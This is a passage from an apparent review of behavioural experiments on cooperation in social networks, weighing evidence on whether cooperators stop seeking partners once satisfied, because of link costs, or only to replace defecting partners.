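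As evidence, the researchers report how a player's cooperation correlated in each round with how many proposals that player sent and how many of them led to a link. Players who cooperated less sent more proposals and held fewer links, and both patterns grew stronger over time.

These proposals include renewals of existing links, but the comparison between cooperators and defectors still holds. Cooperators had more partners and renewed their links with nearly all of those who cooperated, so renewals made up a larger share of their proposals. If they also sent fewer proposals overall, they must have sent fewer to new partners, so it is fair to conclude that they searched less than defectors did.

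But this doesn't show that cooperators searched less than before, or that they did so because they had more cooperative links. Suppose a cooperator sends three proposals to strangers in every round. In round 3 she also has two partners to renew, so she sends five proposals in all. By round 15 she has six partners and sends nine. Meanwhile, an increasingly desperate defector goes from six proposals to 14. The gap between them has widened from one proposal to five, as the correlations would suggest, but the cooperator is searching as much as she did before.

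A correlation can also strengthen because players become more consistent. The number who cooperated with some partners and defected against others fell from 47 in the first round to 31 in the sixteenth. As more players did only one or the other, the difference in searching between cooperators and defectors would become clearer in the data even if neither group changed how much it searched.

Another difficulty is that two players must propose to each other in the same round to become partners. A cooperator with six partners in a session of 36 has 29 strangers left. If she and every stranger each send three proposals to strangers picked at random, each stranger has about a 10% chance of proposing to her. She can expect a new partner about once every three rounds, and that partner may be a defector. If everyone sent ten such proposals, she could expect more than three new partners a round. So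 once most people cut back on their search, anyone who continues gains little from it. A cooperator who would gladly take more partners might therefore stop searching because so few of her proposals are returned.

The best support for the claim is that cooperators in the low-cost sessions seldom reached ten links, although in round 16 the two sessions had 16 and 17 players who cooperated with everyone, so each of them could in principle have had ten cooperative partners. Either they stopped looking or they kept looking and could not find one another. The correlations cannot show which happened, but the data could, because they include the sender, receiver and round of every proposal. The researchers could have counted proposals to strangers and compared cooperators who had two, four or six cooperative links in the same round.

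That comparison would still be observational, because nobody assigned the players their cooperative links, and eager searchers tend to collect more of them. There were also only four sessions, and everyone in a session shares the same pool and reacts to the same defectors, so the 150 players provide far fewer than 150 independent observations.

Late in the game, cooperators also became more likely to propose again to partners who had defected on them, which players with enough partners would have little reason to do. In the low-cost sessions, they proposed again to an average of 16% of these partners over rounds 1 to 6 and 48% from round 7 onwards. Sohn and colleagues think that cooperators who had gathered several good partners could be patient with new ones who defected, and hoped to win them over. For a player with six cooperative partners, a seventh who defected meant a loss of 48 points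 a round, while a seventh who cooperated brought a net gain of 27. Cooperators who risked that loss apparently still wanted more cooperative links. They may have switched from proposing to strangers to trying to win over players they already knew, in which case counting proposals to strangers would make them look more satisfied than they were.

The pattern is much weaker in the high-cost sessions, where the same averages are 39% and 45%, and the rates for single rounds swing between 8% and 80%. Swings that large suggest that few cooperators had a defecting partner in any given round. The figures also don't distinguish a stranger who defected at the first meeting from an old partner who defected once after ten rounds of cooperation. Forgiving the old partner has more to do with keeping links than with adding them. So the increase in forgiveness is only weak evidence against the idea that cooperators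 had enough partners.

### Counting proposals to new partners

Scholz and Ahn did separate proposals to new partners from renewals. Ahn also co-authored the Seoul study, and this experiment used the same low-cost schedule with smaller groups. The 168 students played 20 rounds in 12 sessions of 14. In four sessions, players knew only what they had experienced themselves. In another four, they could ask their partners to recommend other players, and in the remaining four, they could post and request recommendations on a central board.

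The researchers had predicted that cooperators would send more proposals to new partners in the early rounds and fewer as their cooperative links accumulated. People tend to assume that others will act as they do, so cooperators should expect cooperation and look for ten partners, while defectors should expect defection and look for four.

To test this, they used a computer to split each session into two groups according to who had played with whom in rounds 8 to 17. The split ignored whether anyone had cooperated, yet one group was nearly always much more cooperative than the other. They then compared the cooperative group that earned the most with the uncooperative group that earned the least. Members of the successful group proposed to many new partners in the first few rounds. Later they proposed almost exclusively to partners who had cooperated, and they practically stopped searching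 once they had six or seven stable cooperative links.

This looks like exactly what Sohn and colleagues described, but the group had only eight members, so a player with six or seven links was already linked to all or nearly all of the others. The other six people in the session belonged to its uncooperative group. The cooperators may have been content with seven partners, or they may have wanted ten and found no more cooperators. Distinguishing these possibilities would have required a group of at least eleven cooperators, which is almost the whole session.

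The researchers also picked this pair of groups because it showed the difference clearly. Across all sessions, they calculated how often players proposed to someone they had not played with in the previous round, as a share of all the people they could have approached. In the first five rounds, this share was 41% to 44% in the cooperative groups, depending on what players could learn about each other, and 42% to 45% in the uncooperative groups. Scholz and Ahn acknowledge that, on average, cooperators did not show the early burst of search that the theory predicts.

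Being able to ask for recommendations barely changed these rates either. Cooperators who could ask their partners about strangers proposed to 44% of strangers, compared with 43% for cooperators who had no information. Recommendations did help them find cooperative partners, and by round 5 they had 3.5 cooperative links on average, compared with 2.1 without information. If fear of strangers had been limiting their search in these rounds, better information should have led them to propose more often.

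Individuals differed, however. The highest earner in each of the three information conditions proposed links to 56–70% of available strangers in the first five rounds and had five to seven cooperative links by the fifth. So the people with the most cooperative links were also among the most active searchers, at least at first.

In the two groups that earned the most, the chance of proposing to an available stranger fell from about 50% in the first three rounds to around 10% in rounds 15 to 17. This measure accounts for players with more partners having fewer strangers left, so a smaller pool cannot explain the drop. These figures are the most useful for the case because they are direct evidence that some cooperators searched much less later on, which the Seoul correlations could not provide.

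But the pool also got worse. In the two groups that earned the least, the chance of cooperating with a new partner fell over the same rounds from around 30% to less than 5%. Scholz and Ahn argue that the search process causes this. Players who find stable partners, whether cooperators or defectors, send fewer proposals to new people. Rovers never find stable partners, so they become a growing share of those still looking. Each new partner is then more likely to defect, and fewer rounds remain for a good one to make up for the loss. They conclude that cautious cooperators may stop well short of ten partners, and estimate that it would take several rounds of cooperation from a seventh or eighth partner to make up for one defection.

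On this account, cooperators do stop searching, but only partly because of how many partners they already have. In round 16, a cooperator with two partners would pay less for additional links than one with seven, but she would face the same bad pool of strangers and might also decide they were no longer worth the risk. If cooperators stopped only because they had enough partners, she would still be searching.

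## The case that cooperators keep adding partners as long as each one pays

Cooperators in Seoul may have stopped looking for partners only because each new link cost more than the last. If money is the whole explanation, cooperators add partners as long as each one raises their earnings, however many they already have, and they should hardly stop at all where links are free.

In the game that Wang and colleagues ran with groups of 24, links were free and a player made one choice per round that applied to all partners. A 23rd cooperative partner therefore added as many points as the first (4 a round) and took no extra effort.

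### How fast players collected free links

With the original payoffs, Wang and colleagues ran 82 games of 12 rounds. They varied how often players could change partners (after every round, every third or every sixth) and how many moves players had each time (one, three or five), which gave each player between 1 and 55 moves per game. Each move either cut a link or proposed one. In some games, for comparison, players kept the same five partners throughout.

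When players could change partners after every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, while it declined steadily in the fixed networks. Three partner changes per game were enough to raise cooperation significantly, and further changes added less and less. Cooperation was higher from the first round, before anyone had changed partners, so players must have expected that defecting would lose them partners or that cooperating would win them some. Near the end of the game, cooperation fell as low as in the fixed networks.

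Players added links throughout. The near-complete networks of round 4 appeared in games with three or five moves after every round, and with three moves that is about as fast as the rules allowed. A group started with 60 of 276 possible links. If all 24 players made three successful proposals each turn, the group would gain 72 links per turn and need three turns to add the missing 216. Players who wanted only six or seven partners would have held back moves or refused proposals, and the network could not have filled up so quickly.

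These players were unusually experienced, however. Only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in 94 games (the 82 and a later series of 12), an average of about 21 games each. They had plenty of time to learn that more links meant more points.

Cooperators also took on partners they had reason to distrust. They accepted roughly 40% of proposals from defectors and rarely cut those links later. This makes sense if they were thinking about money. If the new partner cooperates with probability $p$, a cooperator can expect to gain

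$$4p - 1(1-p)$$

points per round from the link, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 20%. Someone who defected last round may well be more likely than that to cooperate in the next, especially in a group where most people cooperate.

Deletions made up only 10% of all moves, and Wang and colleagues explain this in the same way. A cooperator could use a move to add a cooperator and earn 4 more points per round, or to drop a defector and lose 1 point less. But that doesn't explain the later rounds of the fastest games, when there was nobody left to add and so no better use for a move than dropping a defector. A cooperator with 20 partners who cooperate and three who defect earns 77 points a round. Dropping the three defectors would raise that to 80, but defecting on everyone would raise it to 143. Cooperators who met a few defectors late in the game tended to defect rather than cut them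 off, and defection then spread through the group.

### Raising the price of a bad partner

Wang and colleagues then changed two of the four payoffs. A cooperator with a defecting partner now lost 5 points instead of 1, and two defectors each lost 1 point instead of gaining 1. Cutting a link to a defector now saved a cooperator more points than a new link to another cooperator would add, and defectors no longer had a reason to keep each other as partners. For a cooperator, a new partner was now worth having only if the chance that the partner would cooperate was above 56%, up from 20%.

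Under the new payoffs, cooperation approached 100%, and in many conditions reached it, until close to the end, even though cooperating with a defector had become much more expensive. In seven of the nine games in which players could change partners, more than 90% cooperated in at least nine of the 12 rounds. Deletions rose to 22% of moves, and players made most of them towards the end, as defection began to spread. Cooperators were now cutting ties with defectors instead of tolerating them and eventually defecting too.

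Early in these games, players added links much as they had in the original game and built even denser networks. Linking to a defector lost a player five times as much, but there were hardly any defectors, so linking to a stranger was still worth the risk. Fear of defectors therefore limits how many partners cooperators take on only when defectors are common enough to make linking to strangers too risky.

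Only 12 games used the new payoffs, three of them with fixed partners, and both payoffs changed at once, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. The dense networks may also depend on defecting partners having done little harm in the original game and having been rare in the new one. *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) argues that people form too many links in games where they lose little or nothing from a defecting partner. In that paper's own game, two linked defectors lost as much as two linked cooperators gained. Free links fill a network with cooperative pairs only if most people already cooperate. Each group of 12 began with every possible link in place, but in the games where players' choices always took effect as intended, pairs who both cooperated made up on average only 26% of all possible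 pairs when links could change slowly and 29% when they could change quickly.

### Cooperating to attract partners

Players in Wang and colleagues' game could approach anyone, but in Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, a computer chose the candidates. According to Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), who reanalysed the same experiment in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, groups averaged 20 people and started with 20% of all possible links in place. The payoffs were the same as in the data that Zhu reanalysed, so cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour. After each round, the computer drew either 10% or 30% of all pairs and let one randomly chosen member of each pair make or cut the link. Another round followed with a probability of 80%, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

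Cooperation fell over time in fixed networks and when the computer drew 10% of pairs each round, but it held steady at 30%. Players mostly broke links with defectors and made new ones with cooperators. In a group of 20, drawing 10% of pairs gives each player about one decision per round, and 30% gives about three. One decision per round did not sustain cooperation here, although one move every three rounds raised it substantially in Wang and colleagues' game. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that their players could choose whom to approach and whom to refuse. In Gallo and colleagues' experiment, where the computer also chose the pairs, drawing 50% of them per round instead of 9% raised cooperation only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

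In the 30% condition, players made new links less and less often until about round 5, when they were making links about as often as breaking them. This may only reflect the falling number of unlinked pairs, though it looks as if players were searching less despite links being free. At the start, four out of five pairs had no link, and the more links players made, the fewer of the computer's draws gave them a chance to make another.

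Jordan and colleagues examined why defectors in this experiment began to cooperate. In fixed networks, defectors were more likely to switch when more of their neighbours cooperated. In the 30% condition, this relationship was absent in the early rounds, when defectors often switched even if most of their neighbours defected, and became significant only from round 5. The researchers suggest that people cooperated early on to attract new partners, and that this motive faded as new links became rare. In support, they found that players who had just gained more new neighbours were less influenced by how their existing neighbours behaved.

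The idea fits the higher cooperation in the first round of Wang and colleagues' game. But Jordan and colleagues had also expected cooperators in the 30% condition to tolerate defecting neighbours in order to stay attractive as partners. Instead, when their neighbours defected, these cooperators were about as likely to switch to defection as those in the other conditions. New neighbours were also not randomly assigned, so players who gained many may have differed in other ways from those who gained few.

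If people cooperate to attract partners, the number of links a cooperator has is even weaker evidence about her search. In this experiment the other person made half of the decisions about new links, so a cooperator who was happy with six partners and never made another link herself could still end up with ten.

Jordan and colleagues' regressions also suggest that an extra partner can have a drawback even when the link is free. Among cooperators in the 30% condition, each additional current neighbour was associated with about 12% higher odds of defecting in the next round, holding constant the number of neighbours in the previous round and the share who had cooperated. Cooperating costs 50 points per neighbour, so each new partner raises the total cost of cooperating.

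### Why a middling rate of change worked best

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, used almost the same game to find out how fast links should change. They ran 90 online sessions averaging 17 people, and each of the 1,529 participants played only once. After each round, the computer drew a fixed share of the pairs. The researchers tested nine shares from 0 to 100%, with ten sessions at each. As in Rand and colleagues' experiment, one randomly chosen member of each drawn pair decided alone whether to change their link.

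Cooperation held up best at 70%. At low rates, players took any links they could get, including links to defectors, so cooperators gradually gained more defecting neighbours and began to defect themselves. Shirado and colleagues estimate that a typical cooperator had an even chance of switching to defection when about 42% of her neighbours cooperated, whereas a typical defector had an even chance of switching to cooperation only when 86% of his neighbours did.

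Very high rates also hurt cooperation, even though they give cooperators more chances to drop defectors, because one person could make a link alone. Once cooperators have cut most of their links to defectors, most of the cooperator–defector pairs that come up are unlinked. In half of these cases the defector decides, and he nearly always links to the cooperator. At 100%, every such pair comes up in every round, so cooperators can't cut links as fast as defectors restore them, and some cooperators give up and defect too.

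Shirado and colleagues say the results would probably differ if both players had to agree. In Wang and colleagues' game, where both did have to agree, cooperation never fell as moves became more frequent, although the gains shrank. So the best rate of 70% is specific to Shirado and colleagues' rule.

At every rate above zero, the number of links grew and then levelled off at 60–70% of the possible total. This took nine rounds when the computer drew 10% of pairs and one round when it drew 90% or more. Before the levelling off, players often agreed to link to people who had just defected. Afterwards they refused defectors more often and cut more of their existing links to them, but they linked to cooperators as readily as they had when partners were scarce, even if they already had many links.

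We would see the opposite if people stopped wanting partners once they had enough. But the comparison is between early and late rounds, and it pools the choices of cooperators and defectors, whether they had many links or few. The average could therefore obscure a minority of cooperators who were satisfied with the partners they had.

### What cooperators accept and refuse

Looking for such a minority requires data on individual offers, and the best available are those Zhu reanalysed. Nishi and colleagues collected them for a 2015 study of wealth inequality, in 80 sessions of 10 rounds with 1,462 players. *Cooperation, decision time, and culture*, another study of the same data, reports that 1,059 of these players were from the United States and 337 from India. Combining Zhu's figures for faster and slower players gives the following acceptance rates.

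| Player's last choice | Candidate's last choice | Offers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 10,998 | 90% |
| Cooperated | Defected | 7,844 | about 21% |
| Defected | Cooperated | 7,844 | 87% |
| Defected | Defected | 6,258 | 56% |

(The second figure is uncertain. For the slower half of cooperators, Zhu prints an acceptance rate of 23.1% but also 491 acceptances out of 4,065 offers, which is only 12%. If the count is right, the overall rate is 15%.)

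Cooperators refused 10% of the cooperators on offer, and defectors refused 13%, even though a cooperating neighbour gives a defector 100 points a round for nothing. The defectors who refused were presumably inattentive, uneasy about exploiting others, or clicking through quickly. Since cooperators refused each other even less often, their refusals may not be a sign that some of them had enough partners.

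The number of refusals also limits how widespread contentment could have been. Cooperators turned down offers of a cooperative partner 1,067 times in total. Even if all these refusals came from the fifth of such offers that went to the players with the most cooperative neighbours, those players would still have accepted about half of the cooperators offered to them. They must have accepted more than that, because some refusals certainly came from other players.

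Zhu asked whether players who decide quickly, which suggests that they feel little conflict about their choice, also treat new partners differently. Fast cooperators were choosier than slower ones only about defectors. They accepted 92.5% of cooperating candidates, while slower cooperators accepted 88.5%, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for other factors. The data therefore don't support one possibility Zhu raised, that fast cooperators might be protective of their existing neighbours and turn away all newcomers, including cooperators.

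Zhu's models include existing neighbours only as controls, and Zhu draws no conclusion about whether cooperators with more neighbours accept fewer new ones. An effect would be hard to infer from the controls anyway, because they are the number of neighbours, the number who cooperated and the proportion who cooperated, and gaining one cooperative neighbour usually changes all three.

The data and code are public (*Replication package*, 2026), so somebody could probably compare cooperators who had few and many cooperative neighbours in the same round, but the two groups may not be offered equally good candidates. A link forms only if both players agree, so two cooperators who each accept 90% of the time will form one in about 81% of the cases in which the computer draws them. Longstanding cooperators therefore soon have links with one another. The cooperators still available in round 8 will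 include many who were defecting until recently, and other players may distrust them.

A smaller experiment offers a hint in the other direction. Ando, Nishi and Handcock (2025), in *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games*, analysed 20 groups of six who played seven rounds with the same stakes, and links again required mutual consent. The odds of a new link were about three times as high between two cooperators as between a cooperator and a defector, and the odds that an existing link would last were about five times as high. But the odds that two players would form a link fell by about 23% for each partner they already had in common. In a group of six, people with many partners nearly always share some with everyone else, so the drop could mean that players became less likely to add partners as they gained more. Alternatively, unlinked players with shared partners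 may have already turned each other down. The researchers included no term for how many partners a player already had, so their estimates can't separate the two explanations.

### Narrowing as a response to price

The case for this view is strongest if it counts the risk of a bad partner as well as any fee for the link. A cooperator then adds a partner whenever the chance that he will cooperate is high enough to offset what she could lose. The chance needed was 20% in Wang and colleagues' first game, and cooperators accepted around 40% of defectors' proposals. It was 50% in the games of Rand, Shirado, Nishi and their colleagues, where a cooperator gains 50 points from a cooperating neighbour and loses 50 to a defecting one, and Zhu's cooperators accepted only about 21% of defectors. In the low-cost sessions in Seoul, the fee raised the chance needed with every link, from 6% for a second partner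 to 53% for a sixth and nearly 100% for a tenth.

On this account, the Seoul cooperators narrowed their search because each further partner had to be more trustworthy than the last to be worth the fee. The online players never narrowed theirs because a thirtieth partner would have been worth as much as the first. This explanation does not require anyone to have felt that they had enough partners. If the experimenter abolished the fee, a cooperator who had stopped searching at six partners should start again.

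None of these experiments tested that prediction. Wang and colleagues changed how many points a player lost by linking to a defector, but in both versions a link to another cooperator had no fee and earned 4 points, so a cooperator always gained by adding one. Their results show that people keep adding partners when they gain from it, but not that people stop only when they no longer gain. Comparing these results with those from Seoul can't settle this, because the two games differed in more than the fee. In Seoul, players had to decide separately about each partner in every round, so a tenth partner took attention as well as points.

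How players are paid could matter too. Gallo and colleagues paid participants for a random selection of rounds and pairs because they worried that players paid for every point, as in Wang and colleagues' game, might feel in later rounds that they had earned enough and stop bothering about their network. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it does, a player could stop searching even when another partner would still increase their earnings.

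There is also evidence that players did not always maximize their earnings when seeking partners. Defectors in Wang and colleagues' first game were more than twice as likely to propose to other defectors as to cooperators. Yet a defector would earn an average of 2.8 points a round (40% of 7) by proposing to a cooperator who accepted 40% of the time and then kept cooperating, and at most 1 point by proposing to another defector. Perhaps defectors expected more refusals than they would have received, or expected cooperators to start defecting. In Scholz and Ahn's experiment, cooperators had reason to look for more partners than defectors did, but the two groups approached strangers at about the same rate in the early rounds.

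Shirado and colleagues observed that players became choosier over the rounds, which is the hardest finding for this view to explain. In their game a cooperator lost 50 points on a defecting neighbour whether she had two other links or ten, so if only payoffs mattered, she should have been as willing to link to him in round 10 as in round 1. If she worried that defecting neighbours would lead her to defect too, she should have been more careful at the start, when one defector made up a larger share of her neighbours, but players were least careful when they had few partners. They may have learned over the rounds that people who defect go on defecting, and so expected a lower chance of cooperation from them, which would be consistent with the payoff explanation. Or they may have accepted bad partners for as long as they felt short of partners, in which case the number they already had did affect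 whom they were willing to add.

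## The case that cooperators search only to replace bad partners

A cooperator could also search less and less without weighing costs or counting partners. Suppose she plays Quit-for-Tat, dropping only partners who defect, and looks for someone new only when she has a vacancy. She has room for eight partners, and half the strangers she meets are reliable cooperators. In the first round she looks for eight partners. Four of them defect, so she looks for four replacements, then two, then one. Her search has narrowed from eight new partners to one while her cooperative links have risen from none to seven, but she never considered whether seven were enough. With room for only three partners, she would have stopped at three, and if a partner defected in round 15, she would start looking again.

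A player also needs little information to follow this rule. In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, Efferson, Roca and colleagues (2016) distinguish opting out of a relationship from opting in to one. To opt out, a player needs only her own experience of how a partner has behaved, but opting in depends on information about strangers, which she may not have or may have no reason to trust.

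### Whom players leave

In Hauk and Nagel's experiment, students who could opt out decided in every round whether to play with each partner, so their choices show whom players leave. They played ten games of ten rounds. Two cooperators earned 5 points each. When one player defected against a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 6.

Under the unilateral rule, where a pair played if either member wanted to, students who had just cooperated with a cooperator opted out of the next round with that partner only 2% of the time. After mutual defection the rate was 68%. Students who had cooperated with a defector opted out 48% of the time, which is low if cooperators are expected to quit defectors. With these payoffs, a cooperator expects to gain from another round only if her partner's chance of cooperating is above 6/11, or about 55%. Cooperators may have stayed with defectors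 partly because everyone in the group was already a possible partner, so quitting meant playing one game fewer rather than finding a better partner.

When students could leave a partner without getting a new one, they cooperated more often in the games they played, but the total amount of cooperation did not increase. In games that took place, students cooperated 58% of the time under the unilateral rule and 51% under the mutual rule, compared with 36% when they had to play. If we also count the games that did not take place, the figures are 38% and 25%. With only three sessions per rule, the gap between 25% and 36% could be due to chance. Hauk and Nagel suggest that under the mutual rule, a player who opts out also prevents the other from showing that he would cooperate.

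### Three partners and a fee for replacing them

In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, ten groups of ten people played in each of two treatments. Everyone started with three partners and chose separately whether to cooperate with each. In one treatment, the partners stayed the same for all 30 rounds. In the other, players could end any partnership after each round, and the computer assigned them a random replacement. Players did not know how long the game would last.

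Cooperation was higher when players could leave. The network also became more clustered, meaning that a player's partners were more often partners of each other, and the clusters consisted mainly of cooperators. Players knew only what their own partners had done to them, but the clusters could form without anyone planning or seeing them. If Anna and Ben are both linked to Clara and all three cooperate, they keep those links, and if the computer happens to pair Anna with Ben, they keep that link too. If one of the three defects, the group soon breaks up.

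Bednarik (2014), in *Theoretical and empirical analysis of the evolution of cooperation*, reports a larger experiment, run with Fehl and Semmann, that added a fee for replacing a partner. In it, 400 students played in 40 groups of ten, again with three partners each and 30 rounds. (Two of its four treatments have the same design as those of Fehl and colleagues, and some sessions date from 2009, so the two studies may share data.) Two cooperators earned €0.25 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When only one player defected, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator lost €0.10. In three treatments, players could end a partnership for free, and a new partner cost nothing, €0.10 or €0.50, depending on the treatment. In the fourth, players could not leave their partners.

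| Fee for a new partner | Share of broken links that were links to defectors | Links broken after both had cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 12 of 5,040 |
| €0.10 | 89.5% | 1 of 4,828 |
| €0.50 | 91.3% | 1 of 4,706 |

Players almost never left a partner after both had cooperated. The totals in the last column must count each pair twice, once for each player, because ten groups with 15 links each can produce only 4,500 pairings in 30 rounds. Even when each pair is counted once, there was only about one breakup for every 500 rounds of mutual cooperation. *Costly partner switching in human social networks reduces linking*, an earlier poster on the experiment (Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann, 2013), reports a rate of 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is lower than either way of counting gives. In Seoul, cooperative pairs continued about 96% of the time.

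The fee made players much less willing to leave, but it did not reduce cooperation. With a fee of €0.50, they broke only 2.5% of their links, or roughly 11 per group over the whole game. They still cooperated about 20% more than players who could not leave, and cooperation did not differ significantly among the three treatments that allowed leaving. Bednarik concludes that the option to leave was enough by itself to raise cooperation, and that sorting cooperators together played a minor role. If so, leaving mattered mostly as a threat. Players who stayed with a defector often retaliated, defecting 65% of the time when replacements were free and 75% when they cost €0.10.

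A fee also makes roving less profitable. Without one, a player who exploits a new cooperator every round earns €0.40 each time, compared with €0.25 for someone in a cooperative pair. A fee of €0.10 cuts this to €0.30, which is still more than €0.25, but a fee of €0.50 turns it into a loss. This may be why new partners cooperated with each other significantly more often when a link cost €0.50 than when it was free. (The €0.10 treatment did not differ significantly from either.)

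None of this can show whether cooperators want additional partners, because players were limited to three and could not look for a fourth. They also could not choose replacement partners, and Bednarik notes that the experiment allowed active link breaking but not active link seeking.

The decision to pay for a replacement comes closest to search. If players who had lost one of three partners and still had two good ones bought a replacement less often than players with no good partners, that would suggest that good partners reduce the wish for more, even when players have fewer than the three allowed. Bednarik analyses the links players broke, not the replacements they bought, but the data are public, so somebody could check.

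### Leaving a whole group

Leaving is less selective in public-goods games, because a player can't get away from one free rider without leaving the whole group. Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, studied this with 90 students in Karlsruhe, in ten populations of nine. Each population started as three groups of three and played 30 rounds. Before every round after the first, players could see how much each group had contributed so far and could stay, move to another group or start a new one. Moving cost 5 points, half of what a player received each round.

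Larger groups were more productive, but each member got less back from each token. A token put into the project returned 0.6 to every member of a group of three, 0.55 in a group of four and 0.33 in a group of nine. Three players who put in all 10 of their tokens earned 18 each. If a fourth joined and did the same, all four earned 22. If the fourth gave nothing, that player earned 26.5 and the other three dropped to 16.5. So cooperators had good reason to want more cooperators, up to all nine, but they had no way to refuse a free rider.

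In Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, groups with high contributions attracted new members, but contributions then fell and people left. Players who contributed a lot over the whole game did not move more often than others, but they left large groups for smaller ones. Before leaving, they had usually given at least the group average, whereas low contributors had usually given less. Ehrhart and Keser describe the cooperators as on the run from free riders, who kept following them. Populations averaged 41 moves, and no stable communities formed.

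Some cooperators paid a lot to leave their groups. Players started 32 new groups on their own, and in 21 of these the founder contributed all 10 tokens. A lone player got back only 0.7 points per token contributed, so after the moving fee she earned 2 points that round instead of the 5 she would have earned by contributing nothing. Ehrhart and Keser think the founders were signalling that they were willing to cooperate.

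These cooperators left bad groups, but they also seem to have been looking for better ones. Because players could see what every group contributed, a move from a declining group to a generous one could have had either motive, and the correlations cannot separate the two. A founder who gives everything while alone is trying to attract partners, not just replace a bad one. Kobayashi (2014), in *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, followed up with 168 participants and found that greater mobility sped up the cycle of growth and decline but did not change how much people cooperated.

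### Moving without knowing where

If the benefit comes from leaving bad partners, leaving should help even players who know nothing about the people they will meet next. Efferson and colleagues tested this with 132 participants, who played 100 rounds on a 12-by-12 board that wrapped around at the edges. Only 20–25% of the squares were occupied. In each round, players could ask to move to any empty square up to four squares away, and then played with whoever was on the eight squares around them. A cooperator gave up her endowment, which the experimenters doubled and split equally between her and her neighbours. Players saw which squares were occupied, but not who was there or what they had done. They also saw their own earnings, from which they could work out roughly how cooperative their neighbours had been.

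In two sessions, players chose where to go. In two others, the computer put players at random on the squares that players in the first two sessions had occupied in the same round. The neighbourhoods therefore had the same sizes and shapes, but the players had not chosen them.

Cooperation was significantly higher when players could choose, and stayed at around 40% from about round 10 to round 90. In any given neighbourhood with at least two neighbours, a defector earned more than a cooperator. But over the last 50 rounds, cooperators on average earned as much as defectors, because they had more cooperators around them. In the sessions without choice, cooperators earned 0.28 of an endowment less per round.

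Cooperators moved about as often as defectors, in 32% of rounds compared with 30%. But cooperators moved mostly after meeting few other cooperators and stayed where they had met many, while defectors' moves were not significantly related to how cooperative their neighbours had been. Because two players could ask for the same square, players who asked to move also had to say in advance what they would do if they moved and if they had to stay. Those who had just cooperated planned to cooperate again 78% of the time if they moved, but only 48% of the time if they had to stay. So most of these players were still willing to cooperate, but often not with their current neighbours.

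Both cooperators and defectors moved more often as the game went on, so these cooperators did not search less even as their neighbours improved. They could not keep defectors out, so they kept having reasons to leave. But the result comes from only two sessions with free movement, and players may also have moved because it was free and more interesting than staying.

Being able to move did not help sustain cooperation in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015). Eighty students in Lausanne played in groups of 20 on a board of 8 by 8 squares. They could see what their neighbours had just done but could move only one square at a time. Cooperation fell from about 40% to about 20%, roughly what earlier experiments had found when nobody could move. Small clusters of cooperators formed but broke up after a few rounds, as those at the edge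 moved away from defectors or began to defect.

Antonioni and colleagues think the problem was that players could not cut links one by one. A cooperator who moved away from a defector often left other cooperators behind too. That must have made leaving less useful, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same was true in the experiment by Efferson and colleagues. The length of a move probably mattered as well. If a player moves one square away from a defector, he can be next to her again after his next move, but if she moves four squares, she is out of his reach for a while.

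The payoffs also differed. In Lausanne, a cooperator earned 6 from a cooperating neighbour and 0 from a defecting one, the same as from an empty square, so she gained nothing by leaving a defector unless she found a cooperator. In Efferson and colleagues' experiment, a defecting neighbour took a share of what the cooperators had contributed, so they gained immediately by getting away from him.

By the end of the Lausanne games, about four in five players were defecting, yet only 10–20% of players were still moving in any round. Antonioni and colleagues believe that players had realised they would not find a place safe from defectors. A fall in search can therefore be a sign that players have given up, not that they have found good neighbours. A player who follows the replacement rule would have kept moving.

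### How choosiness and cooperation can evolve together

In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) used simulations to show how a willingness to leave could have spread along with cooperation. Each individual in a large population has two traits that are fixed for life: how much effort it puts into benefits for a partner, and the least effort it accepts from one. Individuals play in pairs, and each does best by putting in little while the partner puts in a lot. After each round, either can leave if the other's effort is too low. Both then get a random new partner, but finding one lowers their payoffs.

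According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, which explains the model, leaving a partner is worthwhile only if better partners are available and enough time is left to benefit from one. Suppose a partner provides 3 points a round, the average newcomer provides 5, and switching costs 6. An individual who switches can expect to be ahead after more than three rounds. She can expect to gain 34 points if she switches with 20 rounds left, but to lose 2 if she switches with two rounds left.

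If both conditions hold, individuals who leave poor partners have more offspring, so choosiness spreads. Once many individuals are choosy, those who put in little effort keep losing their partners, and searching for new ones lowers their fitness. More effort is then an advantage, because it keeps a partner from leaving. As the population becomes more cooperative, partners who were once acceptable are now below average, so selection favors being choosier still. The process can start in a population that hardly cooperates, as long as individuals differ in effort, because nobody would gain by leaving if everybody put in the same effort.

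This model has no conditional cooperators. An individual who meets a lazy partner puts in as much effort as before and either stays or leaves, so the threat of losing a partner is the only incentive for effort. An individual also stops searching once a partner is good enough, even if a better one might be available. This stopping rule depends on the partner's quality rather than the number of partners, because everyone has only one at a time.

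### How leaving matches like with like

The model of Graser and colleagues does include conditional cooperation. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner $b$. After each round, the pair separates by chance with probability $1-\delta$, and either player can also choose to leave. Players without a partner enter a pool and are paired at random. They illustrate the model with $b = 3$ and $\delta = 0.8$, so two cooperators each earn 2 per round, and a pair that neither player chooses to leave lasts five rounds on average.

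To deter cheaters who defect and leave, and who could otherwise earn 3 in every round, cooperators can always defect in the first round with a new partner and cooperate from the second. Graser and colleagues call this a trust-building phase. A cheater now earns nothing in the first round and 3 in the second, if the pair lasts that long, so his average per round is

$$\frac{\delta b}{1+\delta} = \frac{0.8 \times 3}{1.8} \approx 1.33.$$

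The cooperators also earn nothing in the first round with each partner, but those are only a fifth of their rounds, so they average $\delta(b-1) = 1.6$ and cheating no longer gives a higher payoff.

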